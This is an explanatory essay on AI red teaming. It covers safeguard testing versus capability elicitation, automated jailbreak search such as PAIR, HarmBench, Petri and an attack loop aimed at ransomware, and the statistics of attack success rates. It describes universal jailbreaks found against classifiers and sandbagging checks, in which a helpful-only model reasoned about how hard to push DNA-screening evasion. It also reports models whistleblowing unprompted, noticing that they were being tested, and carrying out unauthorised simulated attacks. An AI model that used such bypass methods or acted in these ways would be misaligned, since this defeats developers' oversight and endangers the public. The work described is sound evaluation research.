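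No human testers took part, and Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace research with people. The attacking model received instructions written for people, plus an order to follow them carefully and return a list of prompts. A person who gets a strange answer may drop the assignment to pursue it. PAIR also uses the answers it gets, but only to improve the attack it has already begun. People get bored, skim long instructions and bring their own experience, so wording could affect them more or less than it affected the model.

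### The claim to discover unknown harms

Companies often justify open-ended red teaming by saying it can find harms nobody had thought of. Feffer and colleagues argue from their experiment that "coverage is largely a design decision, not a discovery". If the instructions influence which harms testers find, a short list of findings may be partly due to the instructions, and testers cannot show that a model is free of harms they were never asked to look for. Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish the instructions with the results or, where the exact text would help attackers, at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions.

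The point about absence is right and does not depend on the experiment. The experiment is weaker evidence against discovery, because it did not include an open-ended search. Anthropic's original text told people to make the AI "behave badly", but even the broadest rewritten versions named a specific harm. The experiment also counted successful attacks rather than different kinds of harm. An attacker who succeeds with the same familiar trick twenty times scores 100 percent, while one who fails nineteen times and then finds something new scores 5 percent.

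The individual attacks the researchers examined bear more directly on discovery. The Gray Swan instructions came from a security test of a computer system. After they were rewritten for self-harm, they led the model to write an attack about a "Community Monitor" tool for identifying at-risk users. The attack still reflected the instructions' original purpose, although the named harm had changed. Something similar may happen when an organisation gives people a brief adapted from an earlier exercise.

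*STAR* offers some evidence from human testers. Its 225 red teamers received detailed instructions on which rule to break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and sometimes which demographic group to target. The researchers sorted the conversations by topic and compared them with two collections whose instructions they considered more open, Anthropic's 2022 collection of attacks and the conversations from DEF CON. The more open instructions had not produced broader coverage, and conversations in those two collections clustered around topics such as help with crime, passwords and personal data.

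The comparison is weaker evidence against open-ended search than it appears. One DEF CON challenge was about maths, so a cluster of conversations about maths probably came from the instructions. The researchers also used datasets that other people had collected with different models, and they acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment.

A less prominent result in the same paper is more worrying for both approaches, because neither the loose nor the strict instructions led testers to the topics where users most often ran into trouble. The analysis included conversations that real users had flagged because a chatbot did something undesirable. About 30 percent of these fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, which held at most 1.3 percent of the conversations in any of the three red-teaming collections. Another 13 percent fell into a cluster about software and image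 analysis, where the three collections together had 12 conversations out of more than 11,000. Some of this gap is harmless, since users flag unhelpful answers as well as dangerous ones, and *STAR*'s testers could not upload files as real users can.

Defenders of open search can reasonably reply that they need not claim full coverage, because one unexpected failure is worth knowing about however unevenly the testers searched. The 2024 survey found such failures in all six exercises. Defenders can also cite the 2026 results for autonomy and physical harm, where the broadest instructions worked best. *STAR* concedes that strict instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggests giving them the instructions only as a starting point.

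They can add that bunching is a fault of particular searches, and that better design can reduce it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes software that must vary its attacks and spread them across categories of threat. Without the first requirement, it kept reusing the same templates, and without the second, it neglected whole categories. With both, it found 47 vulnerabilities in the model GPT-OSS-20B, including 12 attack patterns that the researchers class as novel. Its rate of discovery was 3.9 times that of human experts with the same number of queries.

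Those 12 patterns are new ways of causing harms in six categories that the researchers had chosen beforehand. Finding them is a different kind of discovery from finding that agents report unfinished work as finished. Researchers who claim to have found "unknown" harms should therefore say whether the harm itself was new or only the way of causing it, and to whom it was new. The shop's recalled cot would be new to the people who built the chatbot but not to the staff who handled the recall.

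Testing for named harms can produce surprises too. *STAR*'s software randomly combined race and gender in its instructions, which let the researchers look for effects of the combination. The chatbot was not significantly more likely to produce stereotypes about any one race or gender, but it was more likely to do so about some women of colour than about white men. An open-ended search might have produced an offensive remark about one such group, but the researchers needed comparable conversations about other groups to learn that the combination mattered.

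Some developers in the 2024 survey used the two approaches in sequence. OpenAI and Microsoft ran red teaming in rounds and used the early results to decide which risks to investigate further. This order makes sense because an open search finds failures worth naming, and a named test can then show how common they are and whether a fix has worked. The sequence also gives developers a better way than a deadline to decide when to stop the open search. If a new round with different testers and instructions still finds new kinds of failure, the list of harms to test for is not yet ready.

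## Drawing out dangerous abilities versus testing whether safeguards hold

Once a developer has named a harm to test for, such as help with writing ransomware, it can run two kinds of test. Capability elicitation measures how well the model does the dangerous task when no safeguards block it. Safeguard testing measures whether an attacker can get that help from the finished product. The results can differ completely, and developers have published both kinds as red teaming.

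### Eliciting an ability

Testers begin by switching off the classifiers and, if the developer allows it, using a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse requests. Outsiders without access to that version have to jailbreak the model first.

Evaluators then need tasks that resemble the harm but are safe to run and can be scored. A team testing for hacking ability might give the model an old version of a web browser and ask it to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software.

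Next, the testers help the model as much as they can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques such as better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, several copies of the model that criticise each other's work, and a scaffold, which is software that lets the model act, see the result and try again. According to AISI, such techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the training computation would. Two competent teams could therefore report very different abilities for the same model.

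Each success sets a minimum, or "lower bound", on what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats this as conclusive, but warns that an ability shown in one setting may not carry over to another. Even the minimum can be wrong if the test is scored poorly. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a badly hidden file has finished the task without showing the ability the testers wanted to measure.

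### Attacking the safeguards

Safeguard testing starts from a statement of what the safeguards must do. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers turn a usage rule, such as a ban on cyber attacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks, and name the attackers they have in mind. It then recommends that developers list the safeguards they rely on. Some block harmful behaviour, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.

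Developers collect evidence only after that. AISI counts red teaming as one kind of evidence, alongside fixed question sets and automated attacks, and wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess it. Red teamers attack the product with every safeguard running, and they succeed if they get it to do the forbidden task. The developer also needs a plan for repeating the assessment.

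The choice of tasks matters as much in testing safeguards as in elicitation, but for a different reason. If the model can't do a task anyway, attackers will fail even if the safeguards are useless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports tests that used only tasks two of the company's older models could usually complete, so the company could attribute attackers' failures to the safeguards.

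### Four combinations of results

A developer that runs both tests for one harm can get any of four combinations.

| Unprotected model | Protected product | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|
| Can do the task | Attackers get through | Hold the release, or limit it to trusted users, until the safeguards improve |
| Can do the task | Attackers fail | Release may be reasonable, but it depends on the safeguards, so the developer must keep monitoring and retesting them |
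| Cannot do the task | Attackers get through | This harm gives little reason to hold the release, but the safeguards need repair before a stronger model relies on them |
| Cannot do the task | Attackers fail | This harm gives little reason to hold the release, and the attackers' failure is no evidence that the safeguards work |

"Get through" in the third row means that the attackers persuade the product to write ransomware, even though the ransomware doesn't work.

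The two kinds of test support different arguments for release. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer might build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular decision. It distinguishes the argument that a model is unable to do something from what it calls a control argument, that the system is unable to do it "given existing safeguards". A control argument fails if the safeguards are removed, and anyone with their own copy of the weights can remove them. A company whose model can do the task therefore can't use successful safeguard tests to justify publishing the weights. The argument also fails if the weights are stolen.

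### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 tasks involved in ransomware attacks. Its elicitation team gives them to the unprotected model, which completes 60. Attackers then try to get the protected product to do the same tasks and succeed with 2.

If those 2 are among the 60, the safeguards blocked 58 of the 60 tasks the model could do, or about 97 percent. Chance can't explain a gap that large. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 50 to 70 percent for the unprotected model and about 0.2 to 7 percent for the protected one.

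The company would need both numbers to judge the safeguards. If the unprotected model had completed only 3 tasks, the same 2 successes would mean that the safeguards did almost nothing.

The comparison is fair only if both teams tried equally hard. If the elicitation team had a month and the attackers had an afternoon, part of the gap between 60 and 2 comes from the attackers' lack of time. The company also has to look at which two tasks got through. They may be the two steps that an otherwise competent criminal could not manage alone, or tasks that any free chatbot will do.

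### What zero successes in 1,000 attempts proves

Suppose the company improves its safeguards, and attackers then make 1,000 attempts without a single success. The reasoning is the same as for the furniture shop's 300 conversations without a wrong address. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^1000, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. The company can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3 percent. For any test without a success, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper limit.

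The result is compatible with a success rate just under 0.3 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect about three successes. Criminals can easily automate that many attempts unless the company notices and closes their accounts.

The attempts are also seldom independent. If ten testers made 100 attempts each, every tester probably reused a few favourite methods, so the company has something closer to ten observations than 1,000. If none of the ten succeeded, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 26 percent on the share of similar testers who would get past the safeguards in 100 tries.

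The bound also covers only attackers who resemble the testers in skill, time and access. Two tests in Anthropic's card illustrate this. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyber attacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. AISI's red teamers tested the same launch version of the safeguards with their own methods, and within a few hours they found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions of that kind.

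### Why a low capability score may mislead

Evaluators call it under-elicitation when a model scores low because testers failed to bring out an ability. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, warned in an example protocol that even after testers have made some effort to elicit abilities, it is unclear whether the model would show much stronger ones in other circumstances.

Small details of a test can change the score. In one of Anthropic's hacking benchmarks, Mythos 5's average rose from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16 steps when the testing software sometimes told it to keep trying after it stopped early. In a virology test in the same card, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly worse than two earlier models and below the 0.80 that Anthropic (2026) had set as the level worth noting. The company attributed this to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme gave credit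 for, and it did not conclude that the new model knew less. A company that relied only on the 0.80 threshold might have concluded that its model had become safer.

Testing may fail to bring out a model's full abilities, so one remedy is to set the threshold below the level that would cause real concern. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on good practice, recommends such a buffer.

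Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is harder to correct because better prompts and tools may not help. A model could recognise a test and sandbag because a high score might lead its developer to restrict it. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 2,440 transcripts of Mythos 5 and its helpful-only version taking tests of dangerous abilities. Another Anthropic model graded the transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate error, and a researcher read the nine that scored above a set level.

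In six of the nine, the helpful-only version considered refusing in its written reasoning but then did the task. In two others, it was designing DNA fragments that had to get past the screening gene-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders, and it wrote in its reasoning that it intended not to optimise too hard for evasion. In the ninth, the model only avoided gaming a benchmark. Anthropic reported no concerning sandbagging by the final Mythos 5 and thought the hesitation probably had little effect on its results, but accepted that the transcripts added some uncertainty.

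The hesitation seems to have been left over from the caution that the company had tried to train out of this version. A safeguard that survives in the unprotected model can make it look less dangerous than it is. The check also depended on what the models wrote, so it could have missed a model that underperformed without showing it in its reasoning.

### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one set of model weights under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Since the two share weights, the difference between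 them in these areas comes from the safeguards.

Anthropic measured Mythos 5's hacking ability with its safeguards off. In one test, the model received 50 groups of known crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser and had to turn one into an exploit that could read a secret file and copy it. It produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4 percent), compared with 70.8 percent for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so an attacker would need more than these exploits to take over a real machine.

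AISI also tested an early version of Mythos 5, which completed the whole attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's card quotes AISI's judgment that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. The simulations had no human defenders, and AISI drew no strong conclusion from the model's limited progress against a simulated industrial control system.

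To test the safeguards, Anthropic used automated attacks, paid bounties and outside specialists. Some of these tests used Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Nearly all the tests were searches for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks.

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker built on Opus 4.7 | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
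| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an existing method | Exploited a Firefox flaw; no universal jailbreak |

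The 88.4 percent and the 5 percent come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared the way the figures in the invented example can. The automated attacker's tasks were short ones that older models could do. It got Opus 4.8 to complete 57 percent of them and Opus 4.7 to complete 73 percent, despite those models' safeguards. This is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are much stronger than the earlier ones, but it doesn't show what share of Mythos 5's most advanced abilities an attacker could reach.

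Another hacking benchmark comes closest to a direct comparison. Mythos 5 gained full control of the target program in more than half of the benchmark's 41 test environments, and Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. But nobody in those runs was trying to hide anything from the classifiers, so the figure shows how well they detect open hacking and is weak evidence of how well they would detect a careful attacker.

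If the private bounty's 2,000 failures were independent, they would give an upper bound of about 0.15 percent on the success rate. Anthropic cautioned that participants couldn't attack the model through their own software, which ruled out heavy automation, and couldn't rewind a conversation after the classifiers had blocked it. AISI's findings were also interim, and it warned against using the time it had spent as a measure of how strong the safeguards were. Anthropic didn't expect the safeguards to be perfect, but it expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it planned to repair them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

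These results put the model in the second row of the table above, because it has the ability but most attackers failed to reach it. Its release therefore depended on the safeguards from the first day.

### The suspension of June 2026

Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the return of Fable 5 the next day.

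Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the safeguards let through something they should have blocked, but an attacker would have gained only what was already widely available.

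This account comes from a company with a lot of money at stake, but its argument is reasonable. The government could reply that a bypass found on a minor task might also work on a serious one. Finding out would take further safeguard testing, and how easily other models did the minor task is irrelevant to that question.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A red team can estimate the last three by attacking the product. Measuring the gain over existing tools also requires capability tests on other models, so a developer can't judge how serious a broken safeguard is from safeguard testing alone.

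Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases but stops harmless programming requests more often than before. The company kept the paired release for later versions, beginning with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### What evaluators call their own work

AISI separates the two activities in most of what it publishes. Its research questions include how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks and, under a separate heading, how effective current safeguards are at preventing misuse. When it announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, it listed "high-risk capability evaluation" and "safeguard testing" as separate items. Its contributions to the Anthropic card are divided the same way, with AISI having "assessed" the capabilities of Mythos 5 and "red-teaming" the safeguards of Fable 5.

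The institute also has a department called the Red Team. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice, describes the department's three groups. One attacks safeguards against misuse, another attacks the controls that developers place on their own AI systems, and a third looks for misalignment, such as a model sabotaging research or trying to copy itself out of its developer's control. Their listed tasks do not include measuring how well models can hack or help with biology.

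The misalignment group's work fits neither test. In September 2026, AISI filed under "Red Team" a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is a measure of what a model tends to do, which evaluators call its propensity. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also distinguishes whether systems may take catastrophic actions in practice from whether they are theoretically capable of them.

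METR uses similar terms. Its testing resources are for evaluating "potentially dangerous autonomous capabilities", and it called its June 2026 study of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a "predeployment evaluation". It used "red-teaming" in March 2026 to report that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In its 2024 comments on NIST's draft guidance on misuse, METR asked for more on capability elicitation and, separately, on robust safeguards. A month later it offered "red-teaming" suggestions on the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, apparently because the rule used that word for tests of dangerous abilities.

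### Whether elicitation is red teaming

Others in the field are less consistent. In December 2024, CSET held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and companies. Its report says the line between red teaming and capability elicitation is particularly unclear and that people often use the terms interchangeably. Some also use "red-teaming" to suggest they are measuring a particular aspect of a model's performance. Participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, though a footnote says some testers and researchers disagree.

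CSET suggests that red teaming a model's guardrails should perhaps always include testing a version without them, for comparison. It also proposes measuring how much testers have to change a prompt to get past the guardrails on different versions of a model, for example by counting the altered characters or words. This would give developers some idea of how much work a jailbreak takes, which a count of successes leaves out. Good results from either method would not guarantee that the guardrails will hold.

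One argument for calling elicitation red teaming is that it, too, can imitate an attacker. AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, and that elicitation experiments can show what a model would offer each of them. A spy who steals a model's weights has no classifiers to defeat, so experts working with an unprotected model simulate that spy fairly closely. Executive Order 14110 also used "red teaming" in this sense when it asked companies for red-team results on dangerous abilities.

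However, that argument covers only some elicitation. Testers imitating an amateur have to leave out techniques an amateur wouldn't know, while those looking for the limit of a model's ability use every technique they have, whether or not any real attacker could.

The term "red teaming" better fits tests for dangerous abilities if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately hiding what it can do. Getting past its resistance would be adversarial in the ordinary sense. For now this applies to few tests, since the final version of Mythos 5 showed no concerning signs of sandbagging.

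One argument against calling elicitation "red teaming" is that it normally has no defender. The testers want the model to succeed, so they give it tools and better prompts. Anthropic has used the term broadly in its biology tests. In some of its "expert red teaming", specialists asked a helpful-only version of the model for help at each stage of developing a weapon and rated how useful it was, so they were at least playing the part of an attacker. But the company also ran a "beneficial red teaming tabletop exercise" in which nobody was attacking anything. Six biologists, each paired with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without specialist knowledge of plant disease outperformed all three teams that had it, a striking result about the model's ability.

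The practical objection to calling both tests "red teaming" is that the label hides which one the developer ran. A finding that a model gives no serious help with biological weapons would still hold after someone stole the weights if the model lacked the ability to help. It would not hold if a classifier had blocked the model's answers, because the thief could run the model without the classifier.

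## Benchmarks, automated attacks and tests written by models

Whether a developer is measuring an ability or attacking the safeguards, it has to decide who writes the test inputs and whether they change when the model refuses. The 500 malware requests in the chatbot example never changed, while a criminal would have kept rewording them. Several methods fall between fixed requests and continual rewording, and developers and researchers have called nearly all of them red teaming.

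### From fixed questions to human attackers

The table orders five methods by how far they adapt to the target, meaning the model or product under test.

| Method | What happens when the target refuses | What a second run shares with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | The script moves on to the next question | Every question |
| Stored attacks | The script replays the next attack in its collection | Every attack |
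| Tests written by a model | Usually nothing, because the model has already written them all | The instructions to the writing model |
| Attacking model | The attacker rewrites its message | The goal, the attacker and the limit on tries |
| Human attacker | The person rewrites the message or changes the plan altogether | The goal, and perhaps the person |

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, like the question banks that Chinese regulators require. Its scores are comparable because every model gets the same questions, but they can stop being comparable without anyone noticing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a development team that trains its next model on the benchmark's questions, after which the score may rise even if the model is no better. Fixed sets can also become too easy to show progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that this happened to the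 company's older tests of forbidden content, so it built a harder set from cases its existing models had not handled well. OpenAI notes that failure rates on such a set are much higher than in ordinary use.

Stored attacks are harder than plain questions because they have already broken some model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports a test of this kind under the heading "External Red Teaming". In a competition run with the security company Gray Swan, people had searched for prompt injections that would make AI agents leak private data, destroy files or send money. Anthropic picked 1,130 of their attacks that worked across several models and replayed them against Opus 5. The people in the competition were red teaming, but none of them attacked Opus 5 in this test. On the next page, Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide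 a false sense of security".

### Tests written by a model

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind and New York University, made the idea of testing one language model with another widely known. The researchers wanted more test questions than people could write by hand. They gave DeepMind's Gopher model the opening of a list, "List of questions to ask someone", and let it continue until they had half a million different questions. A chatbot based on another copy of Gopher answered them all, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7 percent, as offensive.

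Perez and colleagues then began adapting the questions to the chatbot's answers. They showed the question-writing model questions that had drawn offensive answers and asked for more, and they retrained it on those questions. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever its question drew an offensive answer. The strongest version drew one more than 40 percent of the time, but 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked very well, and the model's questions had largely narrowed to that approach.

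So the version with the highest success rate also asked the least varied questions. The 3.7 and 40 percent figures describe the same chatbot and only the questions had changed, so the rise does not show that the chatbot was ten times worse than the first test suggested. The researchers could keep the questions more varied by penalising the attacker for drifting too far from its original style, but the attacker then succeeded less often. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reports that attackers in earlier work repeatedly collapsed onto a few prompts in the same way.

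The 2023 paper also raises a problem that arises before the search begins, because the software needs a classifier that already recognises the harm. With one, the search is like looking for a needle in a haystack, but without one it is more like looking for "a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". Perez and colleagues found failures beyond insults, such as the chatbot giving out real hospital phone numbers as its own contact details, but they had to write a new instruction or a new detector for each kind.

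*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* presents its method as a complement to human testers, and its data supports that. Of the questions paid people had written to provoke an earlier chatbot, 36 percent were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 percent of the first half million machine-written questions and at most 19 percent after reinforcement learning. People tended to provoke the chatbot with abuse, while the software more often got abuse in reply to a polite question, so each would have missed part of what the other found.

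### One automated attack, step by step

Newer attackers adapt within a single conversation, as PAIR did in the 2026 study of testers' instructions. They work in a loop with a target and a judge, as in Anthropic's robustness test of Opus 5's cyber safeguards.

1. The testers choose a goal whose success a program can verify. In one task, for instance, the attacker must get the files in a particular folder encrypted, as ransomware would do, inside an isolated computer set up for the test.
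2. The attacker receives the goal. It is a language model without refusal training, and its instructions tell it to behave like a human red teamer. It writes an opening message to the target.
3. The target complies, refuses, or has its answer blocked by a classifier. The attacker receives the answer or a notice that something blocked it.
4. The attacker chooses its next move on the basis of that response. It can continue the conversation, or it can rewind to an earlier point and take another approach, so that the refusal is no longer part of the conversation.
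5. The judge decides whether the attacker has reached the goal. Here the judge is a program that checks whether the files really are encrypted. The loop ends with a success or after 400 calls to the target.

Many published tests use a second language model to judge whether the target's answer is harmful. An answer that merely sounds like working malware can fool this model, but it can't fool a program that inspects the computer's files. However, a program can only check goals that leave a trace on a computer, so testers looking for hate speech or bad medical advice need a person or a model to read the answers.

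Anthropic reported a very low success rate, similar to Fable 5's. Three outside firms tried the same sample tasks. Trajectory Labs completed one in about 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic didn't expect to transfer easily to other tasks. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and its automated attacker hasn't completed any so far. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts per task and completed none. One completed task is weak evidence that people still do better than software at this, though the hours and attempts are too different to compare properly.

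### HarmBench

By early 2024 there were many automated attacks but no agreed way to tell which worked best. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in the papers that had proposed these attacks. The set-ups differed in how long an answer the target model could give before the judge read it, which nobody had thought to control. Changing that length alone could shift an attack's measured success rate by up to 30 percent.

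HarmBench is a set of 510 harmful behaviours with fixed rules for testing them, including a standard answer length. Researchers may not tune their attacks or defences on 410 of the behaviours, which are reserved for the final test. Mazeika and colleagues also tested possible judges on awkward cases, such as an answer that begins with a refusal and then complies, or a harmless paragraph about something else. Many of the classifiers used in earlier papers did badly. The team then ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack worked on every target, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

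*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* calls HarmBench a "standardized red-teaming benchmark". HarmBench can be standardized and still include adaptive attacks because it fixes the goals, the answer length and the judge but leaves the attack open. An attack that is revised after every refusal can enter on the same terms as one that never changes. HarmBench compares red-teaming methods and the defences against them.

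### Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), a free tool for testing how models behave. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction in ordinary language, such as one asking whether a model would resort to blackmail to protect its goals. An auditor model then invents a scenario for the target model. It may make up a company, play a manager and write the emails that the target asks to read. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, the auditor can also roll a conversation back and try another branch. A judge model scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

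The first release covered 14 models and 111 seeds. In some scenes, the target came across evidence of wrongdoing at its fictional employer, and several models tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as a company putting sugar in its sweets. An open-ended search can show that a model is capable of such behaviour, which an average score over the 111 seeds would have hidden.

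Petri has since become a way to measure behaviour as well. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes later work that builds on Petri to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. In the tests for Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every target. Three judges then scored all 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 scores for each target.

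The scores aren't rates, however many there are, because they depend on the mix of seeds. Suppose a quarter of the seeds tempt a model to deceive its user. If researchers add more such seeds until they make up half of the collection, the model's average deception score will roughly double even though the model hasn't changed. For this reason Anthropic treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models on the same seeds. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) adds that an auditor can only bring out behavior within its abilities, so a target may look good because the auditor was weak. The title of *Audit tools of the trade* also warns that results can depend on the context the auditor receives, much as they did with human instructions and their rewritten versions in the 2026 study.

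Many targets also recognise a test and may behave better because of it. For version 2.0, the developers rewrote implausible seeds and added a classifier that sends the auditor's less realistic messages back for revision. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models said they suspected a test by a median of 47.3 percent. The changes also led several models to take fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, apparently because the temptation was now buried among dull documents and they never noticed it. A lower score on that scale could therefore mean that a model was more restrained or that it had not noticed the temptation.

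Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, so that other companies would regard the results as neutral. Anthropic and Meridian Labs usually call what Petri does "auditing". The auditor adapts to the target, but often it isn't imitating an enemy. In the whistleblowing scenes, its job was to set up the situation and see what happened.

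### The search behind GPT-5.6

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI ran the largest automated search among these examples, with the narrower aim of finding universal jailbreaks. The search combined several techniques, including reinforcement learning, and used over 700,000 "A100e" GPU hours. One A100e hour is equivalent to an hour on an Nvidia A100 processor, so a single A100 would need about 80 years to do the same work.

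OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a fixed set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0 percent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance, though some jailbreaks reduce it more. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 percent of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack's success rate fell to zero.

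Once engineers have changed the defences in response to an attack, running it again is replaying a stored attack. The zero therefore shows that the repair worked against this jailbreak, but it is little evidence about the next one. AISI did find others, identifying universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. A criminal would presumably need longer, because AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring model and see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, which a criminal could not. By launch OpenAI had worked on fixes for the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

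OpenAI published the GPU hours and the final result of zero along with AISI's findings. Without AISI's findings, the picture would have been much more favorable.

### What an attack success rate counts

Most of these methods produce an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons between these rates are unsound because researchers use the same name for different quantities. The name is also misleading, since the rate is usually the share of goals achieved, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. Researchers differ in how many tries they allow for each goal.

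Their main example is a comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2, a model from Meta. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. Generation exploitation leaves the request alone and changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The researchers who proposed generation exploitation reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

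The two numbers measure different things. For each request, GCG ran 500 rounds of search, and the researchers then took a single answer using the final string. Generation exploitation tried 49 settings eight times each, producing 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the method got credit if the judge accepted it, so in effect it succeeded if any of the 392 tries did.

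If a request has a 1 percent chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 percent. A method that rarely works on any one try can therefore score close to 100 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing this score with one based on fewer tries is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one in a medical trial. A fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its own search had worked.

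They also tested whether the unusual settings mattered by giving 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2 and collecting 49 answers per request under each setting. The chance of success on one try stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steeply as the settings became more random.

For example, a hypothetical Model A always answers the same 20 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the other 80, while a hypothetical Model B has a 20 percent chance of answering each request on each try. With one try per request, both answer about 20 percent. With 49 tries per request, Model A still answers only 20 percent, while Model B answers almost all of them at least once. A safety team can't tell from a single-try rate which kind of model it has.

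Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods with a baseline of plain requests, giving the jailbreaks about 50 tries per request and the baseline one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries as well, using a very random sampling setting, on one of the safest models in that study. The baseline then succeeded on 83 percent of requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak had scored 88 percent on that model and most of the others below 60. The two teams used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreaks' advantage came from having more tries.

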